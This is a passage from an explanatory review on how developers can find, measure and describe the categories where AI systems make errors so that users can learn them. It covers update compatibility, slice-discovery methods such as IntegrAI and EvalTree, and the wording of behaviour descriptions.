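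Each participant first watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The researchers placed the failures either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, knowing that a success would pay them 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw failures on hard ones (25 cents).

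People thus reacted less to the errors than the odds would suggest. If the tool kept working at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have blamed some of the failures on their own mistakes. The average bid also cannot show whether they learned the pattern, because someone who had learned it would bid high on one kind of diagram and low on the other, and might average the same as someone who had noticed nothing.

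Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing alignment, which is how well a system's abilities match the user's prior expectations, from clarity, which is how certain she is of what it can do. A calculator does arithmetic far better than any person and cannot hold a conversation, yet people don't find it confusing. A user can learn an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses if it is plain enough or she has enough experience of it. Bansal and colleagues' results with Marvin support this, since workers had no reason to expect it to have trouble with small circles but still learned to avoid them.

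In some fields, human judgement of difficulty is now a fair guide to where models fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own reports of confidence and difficulty did. The experts were rating questions in their own field, and a layperson's sense of difficulty may be much less useful.

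Models also resemble people in the kinds of mistakes they make. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and 46 openly available models answered short problems about everyday cause and effect in which changing one word reverses the right answer. Similar changes led both to make errors, and the models' errors were highly consistent with one another. If that holds more widely, what a user learns about one model's weaknesses may apply to other models. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), wrong answers by people and by language models fell into similar proportions of error types. That comparison covers only the 56 tasks on which both had made mistakes, so it concerns how they go wrong more than which tasks they get wrong.

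Users can more easily foresee an AI's errors when it struggles with the same questions they do, but even an accurate understanding of those errors gives them little to act on. Anthis and colleagues make the same point about factual knowledge, arguing that a person and an AI that know and forget the same things may do no better together than apart. The failures most worth describing to users are those on tasks that seem easy to them, and users who judge by human difficulty are least likely to anticipate these failures.

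### When a correct mental model goes out of date

An update can make a user's knowledge of the error boundary wrong, even when it improves the system's overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose classifier is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

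Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, propose a measure of how far an update preserves what users have learned. The compatibility score of a new model *h₂* with an old model *h₁* is

*C*(*h₁*, *h₂*) = (number of cases both models get right) / (number of cases *h₁* gets right).

An update's score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors and 0 if it fails on everything the old model got right. An update with a score of 1 is safe for any user, whatever her mental model, because no recommendation that she was right to trust has become wrong. A developer can check this by comparing the two models' answers, without tracking individual users.

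In the assembly-line game, an update with a low compatibility score can cost a worker most of her earnings. Suppose Marvin is right on 80 of every 100 objects, and a worker who knows which ones accepts those 80 and computes the rest. She gets every object right and earns $3.20. An update raises Marvin to 85, but in the worst case all 15 remaining errors fall among the 80 objects she trusts. If she keeps accepting the same 80, joint accuracy drops from 100% to 85% and her earnings drop to 20 cents. Even if she learned the new error boundary perfectly, she would earn only $3.40. The compatibility score in this case is 65/80, or 0.81, the lowest possible for an update from 80% to 85%.

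*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* summarises an experiment in which workers judged 150 objects with the help of Marvin, an AI system whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. For one group, the updated Marvin erred only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For another group, the updated Marvin erred on different kinds of objects. These workers earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

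Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance, measured by how well each classifier ranked cases by risk, rose every time. But compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so the new classifiers failed on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Such a large increase in training data is a severe test, and a smaller update might cause fewer new errors. If the old hospital classifier was right on more than 62.5% of cases, a new one with the lowest score, 0.40, must be less accurate overall. This is possible because a better ranking does not guarantee more right answers.

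Their remedy changes what the new model is trained to minimise. Training normally reduces a loss *L*, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. They add a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right:

*L*_c = *L* + *λ* × *D*, where *D* = *L* if *h₁* was right on the case and 0 otherwise.

In effect, a case that the old model got right counts 1 + *λ* times as much as any other. With *λ* at zero, training proceeds as usual, and a higher value makes the new model more likely to get those cases right too. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this tends to make it copy the old mistakes too. In their tests, developers could make the new model much more compatible with little loss in performance, although pushing compatibility close to 1 reduced performance more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts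 the penalty to each user's own cases, and the benefits varied widely between users.

Compatibility protects users from new errors, but they still need to be told about improvements. The worker who has learned to override Marvin on every blue square will keep doing so after Marvin becomes reliable on the large ones, and will give up 4 cents each time. A published behaviour description becomes outdated in the same way, so developers need to revise it even when an update is fully compatible.

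New tools, as well as new models, can change what a language model system can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI added a tool for running Python to GPT-4 in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default. So a user's belief that the assistant could run her code might have been false one month and true the next, or true for her but not for a colleague on a different subscription.

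## Finding the categories where a system fails

A developer has to find out where a system fails before she can tell users, and she has to look again after a large update. She looks for *failure patterns*, which are descriptions in words of categories where the system often errs. To find them, she needs a record of the system's answers and a way to divide it into groups.

### The cases to search

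The record is a table in which each row contains a case, the correct answer and the AI's answer. The developer compares the two answers to mark each row right or wrong, then looks for something the wrong rows have in common.

Mozannar and colleagues add two more columns: the answer a person gave without the AI, and whether a person who saw the AI's advice relied on it. Collecting these takes a lot of work, because people have to go through the cases once without the AI and once with it. In one task, 25 participants did both while looking for traffic lights in photographs of roads. With these columns, the developer can skip categories where people do even worse than the AI, and those where people already choose well between the AI's answer and their own. For example, a warning about fog won't help drivers who already ignore a traffic-light detector in fog.

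The AI must not have seen these cases in training. A model partly memorises its training examples, so it gets many of them right that it would have got wrong as new cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, trained a classifier on American census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. It classified 90% of the people in its training data correctly and 80% of the others, so a developer who looked only at the training data would see half the true error rate. She might also miss the weak categories. A model can probably get unusual cases right only by memorising them, so a category of unusual people could look strong in the training data and be weak everywhere else.

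It is often hard to know which test questions were in a language model's training text. A partial remedy is to rate how likely each question is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) do in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

Everyday chatbot conversations usually come without correct answers to check the responses against. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension that lets users report what they wanted from a conversation and whether they got it. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports on ChatGPT. The students failed to achieve their goal in 23.1% of tasks, although their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, presumably because difficult tasks lead to long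 conversations.

The trial counted a failure only when the student's comment or rating indicated one. If a student believed a false answer, the trial recorded it as a success, yet users most need to hear about these errors. Students also chose which conversations to report. Such reports can add categories that no benchmark contains, but they cannot replace a set of cases with known answers.

### Grouping by existing labels

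Many test sets come with labels, such as the topic of each maths problem or the weather in each photograph. The developer can simply count right and wrong answers under each label. To decide which labels deserve a warning, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two quantities. Let *D_w* be the cases the model gets wrong, *D_c* the cases it gets right, and *G* the cases with a given label. Then

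coverage(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *D_w*| / |*D_w*|

error ratio(*G*) = |*G* ∩ *D_w*| / |*G* ∩ *D_c*|

where the bars count cases and ∩ picks out the cases that belong to both sets. *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 maths problems and gets 100 wrong. The groups in this made-up example overlap.

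| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 70 | 430 | 70% | 0.16 |
| Multiplying fractions | 20 | 40 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Word problems that multiply three or more fractions | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 |

A warning about word problems would cover most of the errors, but it would also cast doubt on 430 right answers. A warning about problems with three or more fractions would nearly always be justified, but it would prevent at most four errors. Multiplying fractions is the most promising of the three categories, since it accounts for a fifth of the errors but only 6% of the problems.

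An error ratio is easy to misread as an error rate. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, which is an error rate of one in three. A ratio of *r* corresponds to an error rate of *r*/(1 + *r*). The ratio also climbs steeply as accuracy approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero. Stringham and colleagues left out one group of problems with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed their comparison, but a user would want to hear about that group first. Error rates would have let them include the group, at 100%.

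They chose 0.5 as their cut-off and stress that the right value depends on the use. They suggest that in medical diagnosis, a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four, may already deserve a warning. Neither quantity accounts for the user's own accuracy, so a group can exceed the cut-off even when the user would do better to keep following the model on that group.

Another weakness of coverage is that it depends on the mix of cases in the test. MathCAMPS, one of the study's two test sets, has 4,900 problems that match 49 school standards from kindergarten to eighth grade, an average of 100 per standard. A pupil revising fractions meets a very different mix, so a warning about fractions might cover nearly all the errors she will see.

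On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one group at or above the cut-off, which contained 11.2% of the model's errors. The older GPT-3.5 had five, which contained 37.6% of its errors. Three Claude 3 models had between four and seven groups each. So there are categories worth teaching, at least for these models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. But a warning about GPT-4o's one group would not have covered the other 88.8% of its errors. Two OpenAI models are too few to establish a trend, though stronger models may well have fewer categories that meet a fixed cut-off.

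Results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, show that categories can pass the cut-off without being very useful to a user. All five mathematical subjects passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5, so they covered 100% of its mathematical errors. A user could learn from this only to avoid the model for this kind of mathematics. In health, two subjects passed and covered 36.7% of the errors, which is a more useful division. No subject in history or biology passed.

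Labels also limit which patterns of failure a developer can find. If a model tends to fail on negative numbers, and negative numbers appear in a third of the 49 standards, the model may not do noticeably worse on any one standard. Stringham and colleagues therefore treat the result as inconclusive when no label shows poor performance, because the errors may follow a pattern that the labels don't record.

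### A tree that predicts mistakes

Behzad and colleagues used a second model to find the groups. They took the data they had trained the income classifier on, replaced each person's income with a label for whether the classifier had been right about that person, and trained a decision tree to predict the label. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 40 or works more than 35 hours a week. The answers lead to a leaf, which is a final group with a prediction attached. Each leaf can serve as a category, defined by the answers that lead to it.

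The classifier got about 90% of its training cases right, so a tree could have been 90% accurate by predicting "right" every time. To prevent this, Behzad and colleagues balanced the data so that right and wrong answers were equally common. After tuning, their best tree was 66% accurate. It was ten levels deep and had 517 nodes, which means 259 leaves in a tree of yes-or-no questions. Nobody could learn 259 categories with up to ten conditions each. The researchers used the tree only to look up a figure for each case.

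Suppose the tree's 66% accuracy applies equally to the classifier's errors and its correct answers, and the classifier is 80% accurate on new people. Out of 1,000 people, the classifier is wrong about 200, and the tree flags 132 of those. The tree also flags 272 of the 800 people the classifier gets right. The classifier is therefore wrong about 33% of the people flagged, compared with 11% of everyone else. The tree does identify people at higher risk of error, but the classifier is still right about two thirds of them. A user who overrides the classifier on everyone flagged improves accuracy only if she is more than 67% accurate on that group.

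The tree also learned from errors on training data, which are scarcer than errors on new cases and may be of a different kind. Fitting it to held-out cases might have helped. It is equally possible that the errors had little pattern. Two people of the same age, education and working hours can earn very different amounts, and no question about those features will separate the one the classifier gets right from the one it gets wrong.

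### Searching for regions

A decision tree needs named columns, such as age or hours worked, which photographs and written questions don't have. Methods of *slice discovery*, the automated search for groups of cases on which a model errs unusually often, usually solve this problem with an embedding. A neural network converts each case into a long list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. These numbers place each case at a point in a space, where a category should form a cluster of neighbouring points. Domino, a slice-discovery method published in 2022 by Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks for clusters of AI errors in such a space.

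Mozannar and colleagues developed a search called IntegrAI, which looks instead for clusters where users choose badly between the AI's answer and their own. A region consists of all the points within a certain distance of a centre:

‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*.

Here *e* is the embedding of the case, *a* is the AI's advice, *c* is the centre and *γ* is the radius. The weights *w* stretch or shrink each dimension, so some features count more than others. Because each point includes the AI's advice, a region can be limited to cases where the AI gives a particular answer, such as "no traffic light". Each region comes with one instruction, either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it.

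The value of a region is the improvement it would bring over the user's prior behaviour:

gain = Σ (loss under prior behaviour − loss under the instruction),

with the sum running over the cases in the region. If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of errors avoided. Suppose users make 30 wrong decisions on 100 night-time photographs, and would make 12 if they always followed the AI. An instruction to follow it there gains 18. If they already follow it on all 100, the gain is zero, however accurate the AI is on such photographs.

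Searching only for gain could produce regions that are useless for teaching, such as three unusual photographs or half the data set. IntegrAI therefore sets a minimum and maximum size for each region, a minimum gain, and a minimum consistency. Consistency is the share of cases in the region for which the same choice is best. In one set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues required each region to contain 1% to 20% of the cases, be at least 80% consistent, and gain at least two decisions.

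The program adds regions one at a time. It tries 100 representative points as possible centres, picks the most promising, and adjusts the centre, radius and weights step by step to increase the gain. This adjustment needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but a point is either inside a region or outside it. The program therefore replaces the region's sharp edge with a steep curve and turns the size and consistency limits into penalties. It runs the search once for "use the AI" and once for "ignore the AI", and keeps the region with the larger gain. It then recalculates all the gains as if users already followed that instruction, so that only further improvement counts towards the next region. Users follow the majority instruction where regions overlap and carry on as before outside them.

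To test the search, Mozannar and colleagues calculated the percentage of wrong decisions an imaginary user would make on new cases if she followed the instructions perfectly. They allowed each method ten regions and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

| Method | Road images | MMLU questions | Sentiment of texts | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8 | 45.3 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
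| Domino | 18.9 | 48.1 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 19.0 | 45.3 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Greedy search from the group's earlier work | 18.9 | 46.1 | 20.0 | 23.8 |

IntegrAI has a clear lead only on the road images, where its 1.1-point advantage is about 33 of the 3,000 test images. It ties with plain clustering on the MMLU questions, is within the margin of error of Domino on everyday photographs, and is marginally behind all three other methods on sentiment. The traffic-light detector alone was wrong on about 22% of the road images, so any of the four methods would have helped a user who followed its guidance, and the choice among them mattered less.

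This test also used more lenient conditions than teaching would allow. Mozannar and colleagues set the consistency requirement to zero, let a region cover up to half the data, and assumed that the user had previously followed the AI at random. The error rates therefore measure how well the regions sort cases between person and machine, and regions that a person could learn might do worse.

In a second test they simulated an AI and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that was good on daytime images and bad on highways, and checked whether the search recovered those categories. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on MMLU questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. The other methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11, and two of them did slightly better than IntegrAI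 on the road images. IntegrAI barely recovered the categories in the road images, even though its instructions reduced errors most there. This matters little if software does the sorting, but a person needs a category she can recognise, and such a poorly defined region is hard to put into words.

### Profiling the weaknesses of language models

Researchers found many of the known weaknesses of language models by following hunches. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey this literature and find that researchers typically begin with a simple test that exposes a glaring failure, then confirm it on a larger scale. For example, researchers found this way that earlier information in a text disrupts a model's recall of later updates far more than it does a person's. But this approach finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Automated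 profiling starts from a model's answers to an entire benchmark and looks for any areas where the model is weak.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates its own labels. For each question, a language model writes a short description of the capability required, leaving out the question's specific content. Software embeds these descriptions, groups similar ones, and repeatedly divides each group until every branch ends in a single question. The language model then summarises each group, starting from the smallest, which produces a tree of capabilities that runs from general to specific.

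To extract weaknesses, the program starts with the broadest group and works down. At each group it reaches, it runs a binomial test, which calculates how probable so few right answers would be if the model's true accuracy were at a chosen threshold. It reports a group as a weakness if accuracy is significantly below the threshold there and in every sizeable subgroup directly beneath it. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak at algebra overall but good at the four basic operations and poor at abstract algebra. "Algebra" would be too broad a warning, so the program continues to the subgroups.

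On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% accurate at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A single score for mathematics would not show this 26-point gap. Zeng and colleagues also checked the weak groups on questions they had set aside, and accuracy there was generally below the threshold too.

A simpler approach is to show a language model a sample of failures and successes and ask what distinguishes them. *TIDE* (2026) includes such a prompt, which asks for the "high-level capabilities" that the failing model lacks. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, models were less accurate in the areas EvalTree identified as weaknesses than in those this approach identified. EvalTree also cost about a twentieth as much in language-model use when each method had to name 20 weaknesses.

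ADeLe, a method developed by Zhou and colleagues, rates what each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences, and the ability to model what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. For each scale, the researchers then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand, using only questions that don't rate higher on any other scale. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta released in 2024, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural sciences.

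An ability of this kind is a property of the model and hardly depends on the test. Llama's average accuracy on the questions behind that figure was 62%. If someone repeated the hardest of them 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same, and so would its ability of 4.3. This is an advantage over coverage and overall accuracy, which both shift with the mix of cases. But a model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the time at that level, and a user deciding whether to rely on it would rather know the level up to which it is right 95% of the time.

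Among the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, larger models scored higher mainly on the knowledge scales. Models that work through a problem at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, gained on logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, on modelling other minds. The ratings also predicted success on individual new questions, and on unfamiliar benchmarks they did so better than predictors based on embeddings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings to estimate the risk of an error before the model answers. Software can handle 18 ratings per question more easily than a user can, but the scales have written definitions, so a user can at least understand why a question counts as risky.

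These profiles describe models that newer ones have replaced, so their numbers should not guide the use of current systems. The methods still apply if the questions are hard enough to produce errors. *FailureScope* (2026) uses 363 hard conversational tasks in 11 skill categories, such as recovering from mistakes and keeping to constraints that accumulate over several turns. It adds 1,098 generated tasks at three difficulty levels, aimed at 15 clusters. Generating tasks can give a developer more evidence about a suspected weakness than an existing benchmark does.

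A profile is also only as accurate as the judgments of right and wrong it is built from. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. GPT-4 appeared weak at inclusive and ethical communication, ranking below much weaker models. But that category contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. A developer who published this result as a weakness would have warned users away from GPT-4 because of how people had voted.

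### Scattered errors, small samples and chance

A search for failure categories can fail when the errors are spread over many types, each with a small share of the total. Stringham and colleagues point out that the resulting warnings are too many to remember and too narrow to apply often. Some errors also do not depend on the subject matter. Song and colleagues describe models that solve a problem and then fail when someone rewords it or changes the order of the information. Dividing problems by topic cannot separate the successes from these failures, because both versions of the problem belong to the same topic. *FailureScope* includes 105 altered tasks, some reworded and others with swapped variables, to test for this kind of brittleness.

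Grouping requests by similarity can also misidentify why a model fails. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) points out that a model may fail at a request because it is weak on the topic or because the request is unusually specific. One very specific request can lower the average of a whole cluster, and the search then reports the topic as a weakness. *PROMPT2BOX* proposes representing each request as a box instead of a point, with the boxes for specific requests inside those for more general ones.

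Even a real weakness is hard to measure with few test cases. If a model gets 8 of 20 questions in a category wrong, its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. A MathCAMPS standard with 33 errors in 100 problems is almost exactly at the cut-off that Stringham and colleagues used, but its true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 43%. *FailureScope* has an average of 33 conversational tasks per category. The problem is worse for accurate systems, because a system that is 98% accurate makes only 20 errors in 1,000 test cases, and every pattern has to be found from those 20.

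Searching many groups introduces another kind of error, because some groups will look weak by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on a random 10% of cases, so it has no weak categories, and a developer sorts its answers into 200 groups of 20. Each group has about a 4.3% chance of containing five or more errors, so she can expect eight or nine groups with an error ratio of at least 0.33, the level that might justify a warning in medicine. Each will look like a real weakness, and a language model asked what its cases have in common will usually give an answer.

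A stricter statistical test reduces these false alarms but also hides some real weaknesses. EvalTree does not correct for the number of groups it tests, and Zeng and colleagues say users should account for this when choosing the threshold. Checking the flagged groups on new cases is safer. If the developer draws 20 new cases for each of the nine groups in the example, their average error rate should fall back to about 10%, and probably none will reach five errors again.

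The fresh cases are also useful when a weakness is real. A group that stands out in a search usually does so partly by chance, so its error rate in the search data tends to be too high. The rate reported in a behaviour description should therefore come from the fresh cases.

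## Putting the failure categories into words

A search for weaknesses may give the developer a named category, such as "multiplying fractions", or only an unnamed cluster of photographs. Either way, she has to write a sentence that lets users recognise the category in a new case and decide what to do about it. If she words it badly, users will distrust correct answers and accept wrong ones, even though the weakness is real.

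### Three rules for a useful description

Cabrera and colleagues wrote the behaviour descriptions for their experiments to be actionable, simple and significant. They derived these three criteria from earlier research and present them as an initial set. They did not compare descriptions that meet the criteria with ones that don't.

An *actionable* description identifies a weakness and points users to the right answer. "Confuses red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers 80% of the time" is actionable, while "20% accurate on woodpeckers" is not. An accuracy figure can fall short even when there are only two possible answers. People sorting hotel reviews were shown that the AI was 40% accurate on reviews of fewer than 50 words and 20% accurate on those with more than three exclamation marks, but they did not become significantly more accurate on either kind. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that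 participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it.

For the exclamatory reviews, "the opposite of the AI's answer is right four times in five" might have been clearer, though the experiments did not test such a wording. For the short reviews, even the best wording could not have helped much, because the opposite of the AI's answer is right only 60% of the time.

A *simple* description is short and easy to remember. "Often wrong on reviews of fewer than 50 words" is simple, but adding "that praise the staff, unless they also mention the price" would make it too complicated, even if the longer version separates the errors better. As evidence for simplicity, Cabrera and colleagues cite the experiments with Marvin, the assembly-line AI, and a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more details of a model became worse at noticing its mistakes.

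A short description can still be too vague to be useful. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", a category that might cover many errors but also many right answers. Users also have no clear way to tell which problems count as complex. When the researchers ask a language model to describe failures, they therefore tell it to avoid words such as "complex" and "ambiguous".

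A *significant* description covers behaviour that is common or has serious consequences. This rule is meant to prevent alert fatigue, in which people who see warnings all the time begin to ignore them. "Wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time" qualifies, since most inboxes receive plenty of marketing. Another of Cabrera and colleagues' examples, that a captioning program can produce run-on sentences, seems a poor use of readers' attention, because they can see that fault without help. The rules do not cover how to weigh a frequent small error against a rare grave one. A developer could multiply the number of errors each warning is likely to prevent by the harm each error would cause, and publish only the warnings that score highest.

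Cabrera and colleagues suggest that quality-assurance engineers and subject specialists could help developers write the descriptions, and that users could report failures and vote on them. They also point out that a description can cover a strength, such as a type of case that the system handles much better than people do.

### From a group of cases to a sentence

Users who have to work out a pattern from examples often miss it. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, Mozannar and colleagues report, people looked at examples from regions where an AI was unusually good or bad and described each region in their own words. Only half of the participants described the regions accurately, and they went on to perform significantly better than the others. IntegrAI, the group's program for finding such regions, therefore also writes the descriptions:

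1. Every case needs a text. For a photograph this can be a caption, or a sentence built from recorded facts such as the weather and the time of day.
2. The program picks 15 random cases inside the region and five outside it. It gives their texts to a language model and asks for a short sentence that distinguishes the first group from the second.
3. It converts the sentence into an embedding, in the same space as the cases, and looks for two counterexamples. One is the case outside the region that most resembles the sentence, a sign that the sentence may be too broad. The other is the case inside the region that least resembles it, a sign that the sentence may be too narrow.
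4. It adds both counterexamples to the samples, asks for a new sentence, and repeats the search for a fixed number of rounds.

If *T* is the current sentence, *E*(*T*) its embedding, *eⱼ* the embedding of case *j* and *N* the region, the counterexamples are

*s*⁻ = the case *j* outside *N* with the highest sim(*E*(*T*), *eⱼ*)

*s*⁺ = the case *j* inside *N* with the lowest sim(*E*(*T*), *eⱼ*),

where sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

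The prompt to the language model includes a short example that shows why the cases outside the region matter. Both captions inside the region mention sheep, and one also mentions cows. The caption outside the region mentions only cows. A summary of the inside captions alone might name both animals, but comparing them with the outside caption shows that only the sheep are essential.

Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a region of photographs that show highways at night without cars. The language model first describes the region as a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. It doesn't say that the highway is empty, because the captions mention cars only when there are some. The program then finds a photograph outside the region, of a city street at night with many cars, and one inside it, of a highway on a clear night. With these added, the model's next description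 contrasts a clear highway with busy city streets. After another round, the description is "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night in various weather conditions".

That is better than the first attempt but still inexact. An uncongested highway can have a few cars on it, but photographs with a few cars are outside the region. "Clear" could also describe either the road or the weather. A user who learns this sentence will apply it to photographs it was not meant to cover.

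Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on groups of everyday photographs, each group with one object in common, and compared its descriptions with the object's name. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, the descriptions averaged 65 when the language model was given only the inside cases, 67 when it was also given outside cases, and 68 after ten rounds of counterexamples. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so this is weak evidence that the outside cases and counterexamples help. For photographs of apples, adding outside cases did change the description from "fruit" to "apple". SEAL, an earlier tool that also uses a language model to name groups of errors, averaged only 44.

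Automatic scoring of descriptions is unreliable. SEAL's description of the night highways, "Highway Nighttime Weather Conditions", did not mention traffic, but it scored higher than IntegrAI's on standard measures of caption quality, which reward overlap with a reference text.

A description that doesn't match its region exactly needs its own accuracy figure. Suppose an AI errs on 60 of the 100 cases in a region. The description fits 80 of those cases, including 48 of the errors. It also fits 120 cases outside the region, and the AI gets 18 of those wrong. A user who follows the description will pick out 200 cases, and the AI gets 66 of them wrong. Its error rate on these cases is 33%, not 60%, so she might do better to keep following the AI there. The developer should find all the cases that fit the description and measure the system on those.

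### Recovering known failure patterns

Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods can find and describe weaknesses that are already known. They used the school standards and academic subjects on which language models had at least one wrong answer for every two right ones, and treated the names of these groups as the correct descriptions. Four methods then tried to produce descriptions from the models' answers:

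- *Direct prompting* gives GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, all the questions that the tested model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- *D5* asks GPT-4o to contrast the wrong answers with the right ones, then checks which candidate descriptions fit a sample of each.
- *IntegrAI* searches for regions of errors and describes them with counterexamples. For this test the researchers set it to look only for the model's errors, without comparing them with human performance.
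- *Mapper graphs* divide the embeddings into overlapping clusters and merge neighbouring clusters for as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio. GPT-4o then describes the errors in each merged cluster.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, rated how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For a set *P* of known patterns and a set *G* of generated descriptions,

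recall = (1/|*P*|) × Σ (the best score that any description in *G* achieves for pattern *p*),

with the sum running over the patterns in *P*. The ratings were close to a human judge's, with an average difference of 0.05 points, though the researchers made this comparison only for direct prompting.

| Tested model and questions (number of known patterns) | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
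|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, school maths (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school maths (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school maths (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school maths (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

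Direct prompting scored highest or joint highest in five of the seven settings, although it is the simplest method and isn't given the questions that the model got right. Stringham and colleagues say that it comes close to a score of 4, but it does so only in some settings. The researchers also ran every method with the tested model's written reasoning added to its errors. With these runs included, scores ranged from 2.17 to 4.47 for direct prompting and from 2.40 to 3.25 for IntegrAI. Adding the reasoning raised some scores and lowered others. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to concern a problem's number of steps instead of its topic.

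One of the known patterns was multiplying and dividing with fractions, and o3-mini gave different ratings to three attempts to describe it. A pupil deciding whether to trust a model on fractions would notice the difference between these ratings.

| Score | Generated description | What a pupil might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division | Doubt ¾ × 8, as she should, but perhaps not ¾ × ⅖ |
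| 3 | Word problems with several operations on fractions in sequence | Accept ¾ × 8 because it is not a word problem |
| 2 | Complex fraction arithmetic, especially addition and subtraction | Doubt sums such as ¾ + ⅖ and accept products |

After checking examples by hand, Stringham and colleagues concluded that descriptions with a score of 4 are usually detailed enough to teach. Those with a score of 3, the middle of the scale, often leave out something essential and can mislead, and those with a score of 2 are useless for teaching. For virology, one of the two known weaknesses in health, the methods produced descriptions such as "requires understanding of biological or biochemical mechanisms", and none scored above 3. A user who believed this description would doubt the model on much of medicine.

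People may also apply a description to cases it wasn't meant to cover. When Stringham and colleagues taught people some of IntegrAI's descriptions, participants seem to have applied one about sociology to questions about moral dilemmas.

The test has two gaps that make it hard to rank the methods by overall usefulness. It checks only whether methods find the known patterns, so it does not penalize them for reporting false ones. It also gives no credit for real weaknesses missing from the labels, which a search through embeddings might find. IntegrAI's low scores therefore show that it described these weaknesses badly, but it may have found others. The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to look for, which a developer would not know in advance.

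### What pathologists wanted to know

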